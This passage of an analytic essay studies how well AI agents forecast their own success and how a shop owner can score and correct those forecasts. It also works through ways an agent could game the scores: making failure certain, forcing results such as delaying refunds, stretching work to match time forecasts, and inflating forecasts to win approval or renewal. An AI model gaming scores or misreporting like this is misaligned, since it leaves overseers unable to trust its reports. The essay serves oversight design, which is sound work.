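Before the work began, the agents' errors were 12–22% smaller than those of the past median, so their estimates contained some information that the median did not. But TokenCast did about as well, with smaller errors than three of the agents and larger errors than the other three. Once the work was under way, the agents' errors were only 2–13% smaller than those of the past median, and TokenCast's were 27–47% smaller than the agents'.

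The agents' ranges were a greater problem than their single estimates. Before the work began, their 90% ranges contained the actual cost only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's. During the work, the agents' ranges contained it 77.0% of the time and TokenCast's 91.2%.

A statistical baseline needs data on similar tasks to forecast well. On an unfamiliar kind of task, TokenCast's errors in forecasting the remaining cost were 47% larger than the agents'. After it had learned from 20 tasks of that kind, its errors were 15% smaller than theirs. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful when the kind of task is new, although there is then no record of how accurate the agent's estimates are on such tasks.

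The shop's principal can put a baseline next to each of the agent's forecasts on day 1. If customers had returned 6% of orders in a typical month, the agent's 90% forecast that returns would stay below 5% would have stood out. The agent might have had a good reason for it, such as sturdier packaging, and the principal could have asked for evidence. Without a baseline, the forecast looks like routine optimism about a minor figure.

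Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking up those times instead of asking the model. The shop could do the same for supplier changes, refunds and deliveries. Even a short list of past cases would give the principal something to compare with the agent's "70% by day 15".

### Whether agents learn from their results

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make more cautious forecasts after seeing their earlier ones fail. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python program. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it did not. Before deciding on each contract, the model had to estimate its chance of success, and it could see all its earlier contracts, decisions and results.

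The researchers chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of fulfilling each one. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that knew exactly which contracts it could fulfil would accept half of those offered and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing over 512 such series. It kept accepting about as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepted about half of the contracts from the fifth onwards, and earned more. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also improved their profits considerably. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

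The successful models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They were only slightly better than before at telling which ones they could fulfil. Suppose a model can fulfil five of ten contracts but thinks it has at least a 60% chance on every one. It accepts all ten and breaks even. Now suppose experience makes it more cautious without changing how it ranks the contracts, and it declines the five it is least sure of. If it would have failed three of those, it succeeds on three of the remaining five and fails on two, for a profit of $1.

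Every model remained overconfident, with an average forecast above 50% even after eight earlier contracts. The models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates and some dislike of risk, so their losses came mostly from the estimates. These were older models, and the researchers turned off any hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its forecast. Newer models that can reason before answering may learn more from earlier contracts.

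In a smaller test, GPT-5 also estimated durations better after Garikaparthi told it how far it had overestimated the duration of one task. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times the actual duration on five tasks before the feedback to 2.3 times on five different tasks afterwards. The change of tasks may explain part of the improvement.

A model doesn't remember last month's forecasts unless the operator stores them and shows them to it again. To let the shop's agent learn from its results, the principal can begin each check-in by giving it the earlier forecasts and outcomes. Going by the contracts experiment, this may make the agent more careful about what it takes on, but is less likely to make it much better at telling good prospects from bad ones.

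Training an agent on its past results might improve its predictions more than showing it those results. The agent could learn which kinds of task it usually fails, which would be useful if it did the same kinds of work every month. But the training might not help it predict how it will do on an unfamiliar task, or recognize when an attempt at a familiar one is going wrong.

### Correcting the forecasts

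If an agent's past forecasts have been too high, the principal can lower the next ones without waiting for the agent to improve. Forecasters call this recalibration. For example, if the agent has said "about 90%" 40 times and the event happened 24 times, the principal can treat the next 90% as 60%.

Few agents will have made forty forecasts at the same level, so it is more common to fit one curve to all the past forecasts. The usual method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and the correction is:

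**Corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b***

The principal or a program finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes. A negative *b* lowers every forecast, and an *a* between 0 and 1 moves the forecasts closer together. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1, a stated 90% becomes 52% and a stated 60% becomes 31%.

Kaddour and colleagues applied this method to the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas making the model look for bugs had reduced it only to 0.30. They don't mention setting tasks aside to test the correction, and a correction tested on the tasks used to fit it will look better than it is.

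Yang and colleagues fitted their correction on 80 of the 100 household tasks and tested it on the other 20, holding out a different 20 each time until every task had served as a test. For forecasts made before the work, the correction lowered all eight models' calibration errors, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.55 without it and from 0.07 to 0.13 with it.

Recalibration doesn't help the principal tell likely successes from likely failures, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. For example, when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the effect of its last action, its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones. Recalibration gave all of these judgments a confidence close to their average accuracy. This cut the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.0003, but the principal still couldn't use the confidence to decide which judgments to check.

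The correction for GPT-5.2-Codex has the same weakness. Because its forecasts have an AUROC of 0.58, most of them would be close to its average success rate of 35% after correction. A principal could use them to predict how many tasks would fail, but not which ones.

At four forecasts a month, the shop's principal would need 20 months to collect the 80 that were enough in the household experiment. Until then, adjusting only *b*, which needs less data, or pooling the forecasts of similar agents would be safer. The principal should keep the agent's original figures alongside the corrected ones and refit the correction whenever the operator changes the model, because a correction learned from an overconfident agent would make a well-calibrated successor look too pessimistic.

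### From short tasks to a month of work

The agents in these experiments worked for seconds or minutes and forecast success, cost or duration. A shop agent's forecasts cover a month and depend partly on customers, suppliers and competitors. Over a month, the agent has time to notice a problem and recover from it, which makes some goals easier to reach, but there is also more time for something to go wrong, such as a supplier going bankrupt. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

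Forecasting the outside world also takes a different ability from forecasting one's own results. GPT-5 had a skill score of 0.28 on the questions about world events that Bosse and colleagues collected, measured against a baseline of always stating the average frequency. In the programming study, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before starting work had a skill score of about −0.45 against the same kind of baseline. The questions and models were too different for a strict comparison, but an agent may be better at forecasting orders than whether it will finish its own work.

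The programming tasks were also hard enough that the agents failed most of the time. An agent that predicts a 73% chance of success and succeeds 35% of the time is badly overconfident, but an agent doing routine work might predict 95% and succeed 92% of the time. A principal therefore can't correct an agent's monthly forecasts by subtracting the error measured in these experiments.

The experiments also didn't test how well agents forecast unwanted effects, such as returns, complaints and refunds. An agent that overestimates its chance of success might also underestimate these effects, but not necessarily, because forecasting them requires predicting how other people will react to its work. To find out, the shop's principal would have to score these forecasts separately from the ones about the agent's own tasks.

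## What does scoring reward when the forecaster controls the outcome?

An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of changing the shop's packaging supplier by day 15 can also sign a contract in the first week, put the job off or drop it. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome, but an agent that runs a shop affects most of what it forecasts.

### Why certain failure gets a perfect score

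When an agent states a probability *p* for an event whose true chance is *q*, its expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The proof that honesty pays treated *q* as fixed, so the agent could only reduce the first term. An agent that can change *q* can reduce the second term too. If it forecasts honestly, *p* equals *q*, the first term disappears, and what remains is:

**Expected Brier score of an honest forecast = *p*(1 − *p*)**

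| Chance of success | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

A lower score is better. If an agent could raise its chance of getting a new supplier to 60% with two weeks of hard work, and it did the work and forecast 60%, its expected score would be 0.24. If it instead forecasts 0% and never contacts a supplier, it gets a perfect score of 0 with a truthful forecast. Partial effort can also worsen the score. For an agent that starts with a 10% chance of success, every increase in that chance up to 50% makes its expected score worse.

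### Paying for success as well as accuracy

The principal can offset this by rewarding success. Suppose the agent earns *R* if the event happens and pays *w* times its Brier score. These could be dollars, or points that count towards a decision on whether the agent continues. An honest forecast then has an expected payoff of:

**Expected payoff = *Rp* − *wp*(1 − *p*)**

To see how large *R* must be, compare success with failure once the forecast is on file. Success brings *R* and a charge of *w*(1 − *p*)². Failure brings a charge of *wp*². Success is therefore better by:

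***R* − *w*(1 − 2*p*)**

This difference is smallest after a forecast of 0%, when it equals *R* − *w*. As long as *R* is at least *w*, the agent never gains by making success less likely, whatever it has forecast. It also has no reason to misstate its forecast, because *R* depends only on the outcome.

If *R* and *w* are both 1, a 60% chance of success is worth 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 to the agent, and certain failure is worth nothing. If *R* were only 0.25, the same 60% chance would be worth −0.09. Certain failure would then be worth more to the agent unless it could raise its chance of success above 75%.

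The logarithmic score requires a much larger reward. If the principal accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, an agent that forecasts 0.1% scores 6.9*w* lower if it succeeds than if it fails, so *R* has to be at least 6.9*w* to make up the difference. Without those limits, the difference can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed reward is enough.

This remedy is only partial. It leaves out the effort needed to succeed, so an agent with limited compute may still prefer to fail if failing takes less computation. If three forecasts all depend on the same price cut, *R* has to be large enough to offset their combined weight. The formula also assumes that the principal picked the right event. An agent that earns *R* for more than 1,000 orders can sell at a loss to reach 1,001, and gets nothing extra for 1,500.

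Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for forecasts that guide a decision. The forecaster's reward is the value of the outcome to the decision-maker plus a small proper score for accuracy. The accuracy part must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse action because its results are easier to predict. A principal who doesn't know how much the actions differ in value can't be sure how small to make the accuracy part.

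The closest human case is a worker who helps to predict when a task will be finished and then does the task. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, point out that if the score depends only on accuracy, the worker and manager can agree on a late date and the worker can slow down to meet it. They describe a family of scores that reward accuracy but always get worse with delay. For a job that takes at most 30 days, one of them is:

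**Penalty = (forecast day − actual day)² + 60 × actual day − (actual day)²**

If the shop's agent forecasts day 15 but could finish on day 12, finishing on day 12 gives it a penalty of 9 + 720 − 144 = 585. Waiting until day 15 would remove the forecast error but raise the penalty to 675. An agent that expected to finish on day 12 would still have done best by forecasting that day, with a penalty of 576.

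Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can work slowly but can't pass off an unfinished task as finished. An agent breaks that assumption if it counts a change of supplier as complete when only the contract has been signed, so the principal still has to check the completion date.

Preventing sabotage can be expensive when there are several forecasters. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company whose staff bet on whether a product will be released successfully, which could reward an employee for sabotaging it. The paper characterises the proper scoring rules that never reward actions against the principal's interests. In the worst case, these safeguards multiply the total payment by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

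### Forecasts that change what people do

An agent can also influence an outcome by making a forecast that somebody reads. If it gives an 80% chance of more than 1,000 orders, the owner may buy extra stock and promote the best-seller, which makes that outcome more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. If the probability starts at 70% and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating 80%. This raises the true probability to 72.5%. The forecaster accepts a small error in exchange for a more predictable event.

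Chan then adds audits that are more likely to catch a forecaster the further its forecast is from the original probability. In the same example, a moderately heavy penalty reduces the best forecast to 72%. A heavier one brings it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes 70% the best forecast under any strictly proper rule. Replacing the rule with a flat fee does, because the forecast then affects the payoff only through the audit. Chan admits that it is unclear how an audit could penalize an algorithm, and that an auditor may not know the true probability either.

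Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use another standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the forecast's own effect into account. In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the rule favours 10% and 90% equally, even though a 90% chance of a run is much worse for the bank.

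The best-scoring forecast often isn't a fixed point, meaning it doesn't match the probabilities that result from it. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the average distance between the two was 0.10. The cases were simple and randomly generated, so this shows only that the errors need not be tiny.

For questions with two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the result can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. Such a rule has to be very uneven. It might penalize a small error near 67% far more than the same error near 50%, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the principal demands more accuracy. With three or more outcomes, such as a supplier change that comes on time, late or never, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can do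 this. The smallest limit on error the principal can guarantee then grows with the forecast's influence.

Conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible action, solve part of the problem. But Boeken and colleagues show that an ordinary score can still reward dishonesty, because nobody checks the forecast for the action not taken. Suppose the shop's owner asks how likely each of two suppliers is to deliver on time and picks the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for the first supplier and 25% for the second. An honest agent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If the agent instead reports 20% for the first supplier, the owner picks the second, and the agent's accurate forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.19.

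One of their remedies is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. If *n* comparable deliveries all had the same forecast, and a share *s* of them arrived on time, the corrected score is:

**(*s* − forecast)² − *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*n* − 1)**

With the correction, an honest forecaster scores 0 on average, whether the deliveries are certain to fail or as unpredictable as a coin toss. The agent therefore gains nothing by making failure certain, but it also has no reason to make the deliveries succeed. The correction needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't be used for a supplier change that happens only once.

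In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, which removes their incentive to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. This method suits a panel of advisers better than an agent that carries out the work itself.

The assumptions behind these results fit some of the shop agent's forecasts better than others. The two-outcome theorem needs a limit on the forecast's influence, which is plausible when the forecast is about customers, since most of them will never hear of it. The theorem doesn't help when the forecast is about the agent's own actions. The agent can forecast either a 0% or a 100% chance of changing supplier and then make the forecast come true, so both are fixed points, and one of them is useless to the owner. Oesterheld and colleagues study influence through the forecast itself and, like Shi and Bacon, treat a forecaster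 who acts afterwards as a separate problem.

Conditional forecasts work best where other people determine the result once the agent has acted. Customers decide whether to order after a price cut, but if the forecast assumes only the price cut, the agent can still influence orders by advertising more or neglecting the product page. Audits suit AI agents better than they suit most human experts, because the principal can keep a log of everything the agent did. But the log won't contain the true probability, which Chan's audit compares with the forecast.

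### Ways to score well without good work

All of this theory assumes a forecaster that tries to maximise its score. Present-day agents may not try to maximise a score that they only read about in their instructions. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models 240 times on 60 personal-assistant tasks and found that wording the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success. The experiment measured task success, not honesty in forecasting, so it is only indirect evidence.

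An agent's owner can produce the same distortions even if the agent has no such motive. An owner who tries several models and sets of instructions and keeps whichever gets the best forecast scores may be selecting the ones that happen to choose easy targets. Training on the scores could have a similar effect.

| Way to score well | Example in the shop | Evidence in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target | Forecasting more than 100 orders in a shop that usually gets 1,000 | Inferred from managers |
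| Low promise | Forecasting 800 orders while expecting 1,100, to get credit for beating it | Inferred; agents more often promise too much |
| Vague event | "Customers will respond well to the new packaging" | Vague goals observed, but not as a way to improve a score |
| Safe but useless task | Rewriting product descriptions and leaving the supplier problem alone | Inferred from the scoring formula |
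| Stopping once the target is met | Ending all advertising at order 1,001 | Inferred from workers and managers |
| Forcing the result | Delaying refunds until day 31 to keep returns under 5% | Shortcuts observed, but not to protect a forecast |

The shop's agent could also cancel a plan when its forecast is about to fail, so that the forecast no longer counts.

Promising less than it expects to deliver doesn't improve an agent's proper score, because misstating its belief makes the forecast less accurate. A low promise helps only when the principal gives credit for beating the forecast. Choosing an easy target can earn a good score under any scoring rule, because the agent can honestly be almost certain of meeting it. The shop's principal can counter this by setting a standing list of subjects and thresholds that matter to a decision, or by comparing the forecast with a baseline. If the baseline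 also predicts more than 100 orders, the agent's forecast shows no skill.

In studies that compared agents' promises with their results, the agents mostly promised too much. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was 13 to 40 points too high, even though the prompt asked about the main risk. The models had nothing to gain from a low forecast, so the result shows how they err by default, not what they would do if a principal rewarded them for beating expectations.

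*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Most forecasts were too long: 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Fable 5.1. Ordinary error seems more likely than deliberate padding, since the agents had no deadline to meet, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o had also tended to overestimate how long their tasks would take.

The same study shows that an agent could make its own time forecasts come true. Astra's forecasts were typically off from its natural running time by a factor of 2.9, but when asked to take a particular amount of time, it typically came within a factor of 1.18. If a principal scored only time forecasts, Astra could score well by stretching its work to fit them, without learning to predict its natural running time.

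*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents taking shortcuts that happen to produce correct answers, or causing harm that a correct final result would hide. This is enough reason to check how the shop's returns stayed below 5%.

### Managers and their budget targets

Companies have long paid people according to forecasts of results they partly control. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that a manager who earns a bonus for meeting a budget target will try to get an easy target, and will then meet it even if doing so harms the company.

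In one of his cases, a vice president at a drinks company underpredicted demand so that he could easily exceed the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. In another, managers at an equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time for their bonuses. They finished assembling the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great cost.

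A manager's bonus usually starts at about 80% of the target and stops growing at about 120%. A manager just below 80% has reason to bring next year's sales forward. One who can't reach 80% loses nothing more by doing worse, and may move next year's costs into this year to make the next bonus easier to earn. A manager near 120% has little reason to sell more that year. The shop's agent could also shift a cost to stay under its $2,000 advertising ceiling, by asking the platform to date an invoice on day 31.

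Jensen's remedy is to keep using budgets for planning but make pay a linear function of what people achieve, so that the target has no effect on it. If pay follows a curve instead, even a smooth one, it can reward managers for making their results vary. In his example, the bonus is $10,000 for reaching 80% of budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. A manager who alternates between 80% and 120% averages $15,000 a year, compared with $12,000 for meeting the budget every year.

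Paying people in a straight line with results doesn't stop them from falsifying those results, as he acknowledges, so companies still need to check them. He expects companies with target-based bonuses to gain 50–100% in productivity by replacing them, but his evidence is thin. It comes largely from one machine shop, where Donald Roy worked for almost a year and secretly recorded his own and his colleagues' output. Still, an agent has the same incentive as a manager if a small change in a result decides a large reward.

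### A Soviet bonus for honest targets

Soviet planners needed to know what each enterprise would produce, because other enterprises depended on its output, but managers understated their capacity so that they would get lower targets. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) analyses a reform introduced in 1971 that let each enterprise choose its own target and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result.

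The planners first set a tentative target *T* with a bonus *B*. The enterprise replaces *T* with its own target *t* and later produces *y*. Three rates, with α smaller than β and β smaller than γ, determine what it receives:

**Bonus = *B* + β(*t* − *T*) + α(*y* − *t*) if the enterprise meets its target**

**Bonus = *B* + β(*t* − *T*) − γ(*t* − *y*) if it falls short**

Suppose the enterprise earns 2 for each unit of its target and 1 for each unit above it, and loses 3 for each unit it falls short. If it raises the target by one unit and still beats it, it gains 1, because it earns 2 for the higher target but gives up the 1 it would have earned for that unit as surplus. If it falls short, it loses 1, because the penalty of 3 exceeds the 2 it earns for the higher target. It should therefore keep raising the target until the two cases are equally likely, which happens at the median, the figure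 it has an even chance of reaching.

For other rates, the best target is the one for which:

**Chance of meeting the target = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)**

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, this is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = ½. A principal who wants targets the agent will meet nine times in ten could use rates of 1, 1.2 and 3.

Suppose the shop's tentative target is 1,000 orders, for a bonus of 1,000 points, and the shop gets 1,100 orders.

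| Target the agent chose | Bonus for 1,100 orders |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 + 0 + 100 = 1,100 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 + 200 + 0 = 1,200 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 + 400 − 300 = 1,100 |

With these rates, the formula simplifies to a fixed amount plus 2 points per order, minus 1 point for each order by which the target was off. This formula works for the same reason as setting *R* to at least *w*. The agent always earns more from another order than it could lose in accuracy, so it has no reason to turn customers away to hit its target.

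Weitzman suggests that β should reflect the value of an extra unit promised in advance, α the value of one that arrives unexpectedly, and γ the damage from being one unit short. A shop that has to order stock weeks ahead would want a large gap between the rates. Enterprises that dislike risk choose lower targets than the formula implies. Weitzman declined to give a final verdict on the scheme before seeing how it worked in practice. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to risk aversion, several objectives and a second period, in which planners adjust targets based on past results.

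### How good results raise the next target

That second period introduces the ratchet effect. If planners base the next target on the last result, an enterprise that does well gets a harder target next time, so it may hold back. Weitzman leaves this problem out of his mathematics and says that the reform only reduced it, by fixing targets and rates for five years at a time.

Under his formula, an agent that forecasts 100 extra orders for March and brings them in earns 200 points. If the owner then raises the tentative target by 100 and never lowers it, the agent loses 200 points in April and every month after. An agent that expects to work for a year would score higher overall by not bringing in the extra orders.

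Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, question the conventional view that managers always produce less than they could when higher output raises their future targets. The effect on output depends on the bonus and on how much future rewards matter to the manager. An AI agent that expects its principal to replace it next month has little reason to hold back now to keep next month's target low.

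Baseline forecasts can introduce a ratchet too. An owner who compares each forecast with the shop's recent average to measure foresight could easily start treating that average as the minimum the agent should achieve. The owner could keep the performance target separate from the forecast baseline by fixing the target for a year and updating only the baseline.

### Ofgem and the cost of running energy networks

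Ofgem, which regulates Britain's energy networks, tried a version of the same idea with private companies. It decides how much the companies may charge customers, but they know their costs better than Ofgem does. A company that overstates its future costs can get a generous allowance and keep part of what it doesn't spend.

Under the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), Ofgem compared each company's cost forecast with a benchmark that gave more weight to Ofgem's own view. According to Utility Week, a trade magazine, the difference determined the company's "sharing factor", the share of any underspend it could keep. The company also received a reward or penalty at the outset. The consultancy Oxera describes such menus as a way to reveal the truth, since low-cost and high-cost companies find different options profitable.

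For example, in a simplified menu with a £100 million benchmark, a company that forecasts £90 million keeps 60% of any saving against the benchmark and bears 60% of any overspend. For a company that forecasts £110 million, both shares are 40%.

| What the company really expects to spend | Result if it forecasts £90 million | Result if it forecasts £110 million |
|---|---|---|
| £90 million | Gains £6 million | Gains £4 million |
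| £110 million | Loses £6 million | Loses £4 million |

Each company does best by forecasting honestly, as long as its forecast doesn't affect the benchmark. But Ofgem calculated the benchmark from its own estimates and the companies' resubmitted plans. If a forecast of £110 million raised the benchmark to £105 million, the low-cost company would gain 40% of £15 million, or £6 million, by exaggerating, and an honest forecast would no longer earn it more.

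More than halfway through the RIIO-1 price controls, Ofgem (2018) reported that companies' forecasts in three sectors had been systematically higher than the costs they then expected. The companies might have become more efficient, or they might have inflated their forecasts from the start. Ofgem couldn't separate the two explanations, and this doubt led it to reassess the IQI, which it later planned to drop from the next round of controls.

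Some of the companies' success had causes that did not involve misleading anyone. CEPA (2018), in a review for Ofgem, found that the regulator had based its allowances for replacing iron gas mains on an older, more expensive approach and its targets for power cuts on outdated data.

Frontier, a consultancy, gives a more favourable account in a report for New Zealand's electricity networks, which such a scheme would regulate. It says the IQI led companies to put more effort into efficient and accurate forecasts. This is compatible with Ofgem's finding, because a company can forecast its costs carefully and then submit a higher figure.

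British Gas, which buys the networks' services, challenged how Ofgem had adjusted the upfront payments for electricity distributors. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the competition authority partly agreed and cut the distributors' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%. By the third round of controls, a Business Plan Incentive rewarded plans for being high-quality, credible and efficient (Oxera, 2025), which requires more judgement from the regulator than a formula for forecast error.

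An owner whose agent keeps beating its forecasts faces Ofgem's problem on a smaller scale. If the agent forecasts 900 orders and gets 1,100, the reason could be good work, luck or a low forecast. An independent forecast helps the owner tell these apart only if it uses none of the agent's own figures.

### When the score decides whether the agent continues

Jensen's separation of planning from pay suggests using forecast scores only as information. The principal would use them to correct the agent's next forecasts and to see which subjects it understands poorly. It would judge the agent's work by its results and conduct. The agent would then gain nothing from setting an easy target or forcing the result to match its forecast. But it would also gain nothing from forecasting carefully, unless its instructions or training gave it another reason to do so.

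Keeping scores separate from rewards is hard in practice, because the person who reads the scores at a check-in also decides whether the agent continues. Jensen counts promotions as rewards along with bonuses, and for an agent the equivalents are renewal, a larger budget and wider permissions. Su treats continued operation as one way a principal can give an agent incentives. If a principal says the scores are only for information but then ends the contract of the agent with the worst scores, the principal has tied the largest available reward to them.

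The prospect of renewal can distort an agent's forecasts from the first day. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent whose forecast is scored for accuracy and also used by the principal to decide whether to approve the agent's proposal. In the paper's main example, the principal would like to approve anything with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.09 on the Brier score. That is enough to offset the expected penalty for saying 70% when the agent believes 40%, which is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09.

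The principal can allow for this by setting the bar at 70%. Agents then gain from reporting 70% or more only if their true chance is above 40%. The decisions are as good as if every agent had told the truth, but every agent whose true chance is between 40% and 70% now reports 70%, so the figure is useless for ordering stock.

This works only if the principal knows how much approval is worth to the agent. If it is worth more than 0.36 Brier points, an agent with a 40% chance of success will report 100% to get approved, and no approval threshold can separate good proposals from bad ones. The Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1, so renewal for another month could easily be worth more than 0.36 to an agent that values its continued operation.

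A gradual reward causes a distortion that is easier to correct. If the same 0.09 reward increased linearly with the forecast, for example as a larger advertising budget, every forecast except those close to 100% would be 4.5 percentage points too high, and the principal could subtract the excess. But Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a linear rule can't also approve all the good proposals and reject all the bad ones.

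Krause and colleagues (2021) show that when only the forecaster with the best score wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. An owner who ran ten shop agents and renewed only the best forecaster would encourage bold guesses, and after one month might well renew an agent that had just been lucky.

An owner who needs an honest probability for a large decision can ask a separate agent that doesn't help run the shop and whose renewal doesn't depend on the answer. This agent can't make its forecast come true by ignoring the supplier's emails. However, it will know less about the negotiations with the supplier, and it may share the first agent's optimism if both run on the same model.

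## How should a plan be changed between check-ins?

On day 10 the shop's costs rose, so the agent cancelled the price cut it had planned for day 15. An agent that never departed from its plan would have cut the price anyway. But if an agent may rewrite its plan at any time, the principal has no fixed plan to compare its actions with.

### Monitoring a plan while it runs

Robot designers faced the first half of this problem more than fifty years ago. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's sequence of actions, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. The robot's sensors could be wrong and its actions could fail, so the plan might stop fitting the situation at any point. Replanning after every action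 would have dealt with most of these problems, but it required too much computation.

PLANEX checked at every step whether the plan had worked so far, which part still had to run, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world. For each step, it had a list of the conditions under which the plan would still reach the goal from that step onwards. After each action, it worked backwards from the goal until it found a step whose conditions all held, and the robot carried out that step next.

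PLANEX let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat ones that had failed. In a hypothetical example, the robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there and uses that one. PLANEX triggered replanning only when no part of the old plan still applied. Even then, a few extra actions were usually enough to get back to the old plan.

These checks would not have stopped the shop's price cut. On day 10 the agent could still have cut the price, and the cut would probably still have brought in orders, but it was no longer worth making. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues describe a later method by Fritz and McIlraith that covers this case. It attaches to each step the conditions under which the plan is still the best one, and makes a new plan when any of those conditions fails. For the price cut, the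 condition might be that the best-seller costs the shop less than $13.

### Repairing a plan or making a new one

When a plan stops working, an agent can adapt it or start again. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches and found that their repair method kept more of the old plan than replanning did, and could also produce the new one more efficiently. They measured stability by counting the actions that differ:

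**Plan distance = actions found only in the old plan + actions found only in the new plan**

*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) gives the example of an agent that meets a wall while crossing a grid to fetch a key. The shortest new route takes six moves but has a distance of 11 from the original plan. The stable plan, which goes round the wall and rejoins the old path, takes eight moves and has a distance of 7.

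That drawback can be worth accepting when people have already checked the old plan. Saetti and Scala point out that people find a similar plan easier to follow, and Talamadupula and colleagues describe planetary rovers whose human controllers have to vet every change. A shop owner who spent half an hour on the original plan would rather read about one cancelled action than a whole new plan.

However, plan distance is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Cancelling the price cut and dropping a plan to reword one product description both have a distance of 1. Talamadupula and colleagues note that the measure also ignores the order of actions, so paying a supplier before inspecting the goods would count as the same plan as paying afterward.

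They also argue that an agent should consider who is relying on the plan. In their example, one rover plans to send another rover's experimental results back to base, so it can't drop that task without spoiling the other rover's plan. The shop's owner might have bought extra stock for the sale or told regular customers about it. Cancelling the price cut would still have a distance of 1, but the owner would want to know before it was cancelled.

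### Is a plan still useful if its author may depart from it?

Scientists disagree about how useful preregistration is if researchers are allowed to change their plans. The dispute is mostly about severity, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo defines it. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false.

Suppose the shop's agent claims that discounts bring in orders. Without a discount, the shop gets more than 1,000 orders in half of months and more than 1,300 in one month out of 20. If the test requires more than 1,000 orders in a month with a discount, the claim has a 50% chance of passing even if discounts do nothing. A test that required more than 1,300 would be much more severe, because a false claim would fail it 95% of the time.

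Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can also make its conclusions more valid. He discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, untested assumptions that prove false, and supporting hypotheses that fail. For example, if the shop's database had been counting some orders twice, correcting the count would make it harder for a false claim about discounts to pass. Claesen and colleagues also consider it bad judgement to follow a deficient plan strictly.

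Rubin (2025) replies in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that a plan that permits deviations makes severity no clearer than having no plan. In his example, a researcher plans to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups vary by the same amount. The groups turn out to vary by different amounts, so the researcher sensibly switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption.

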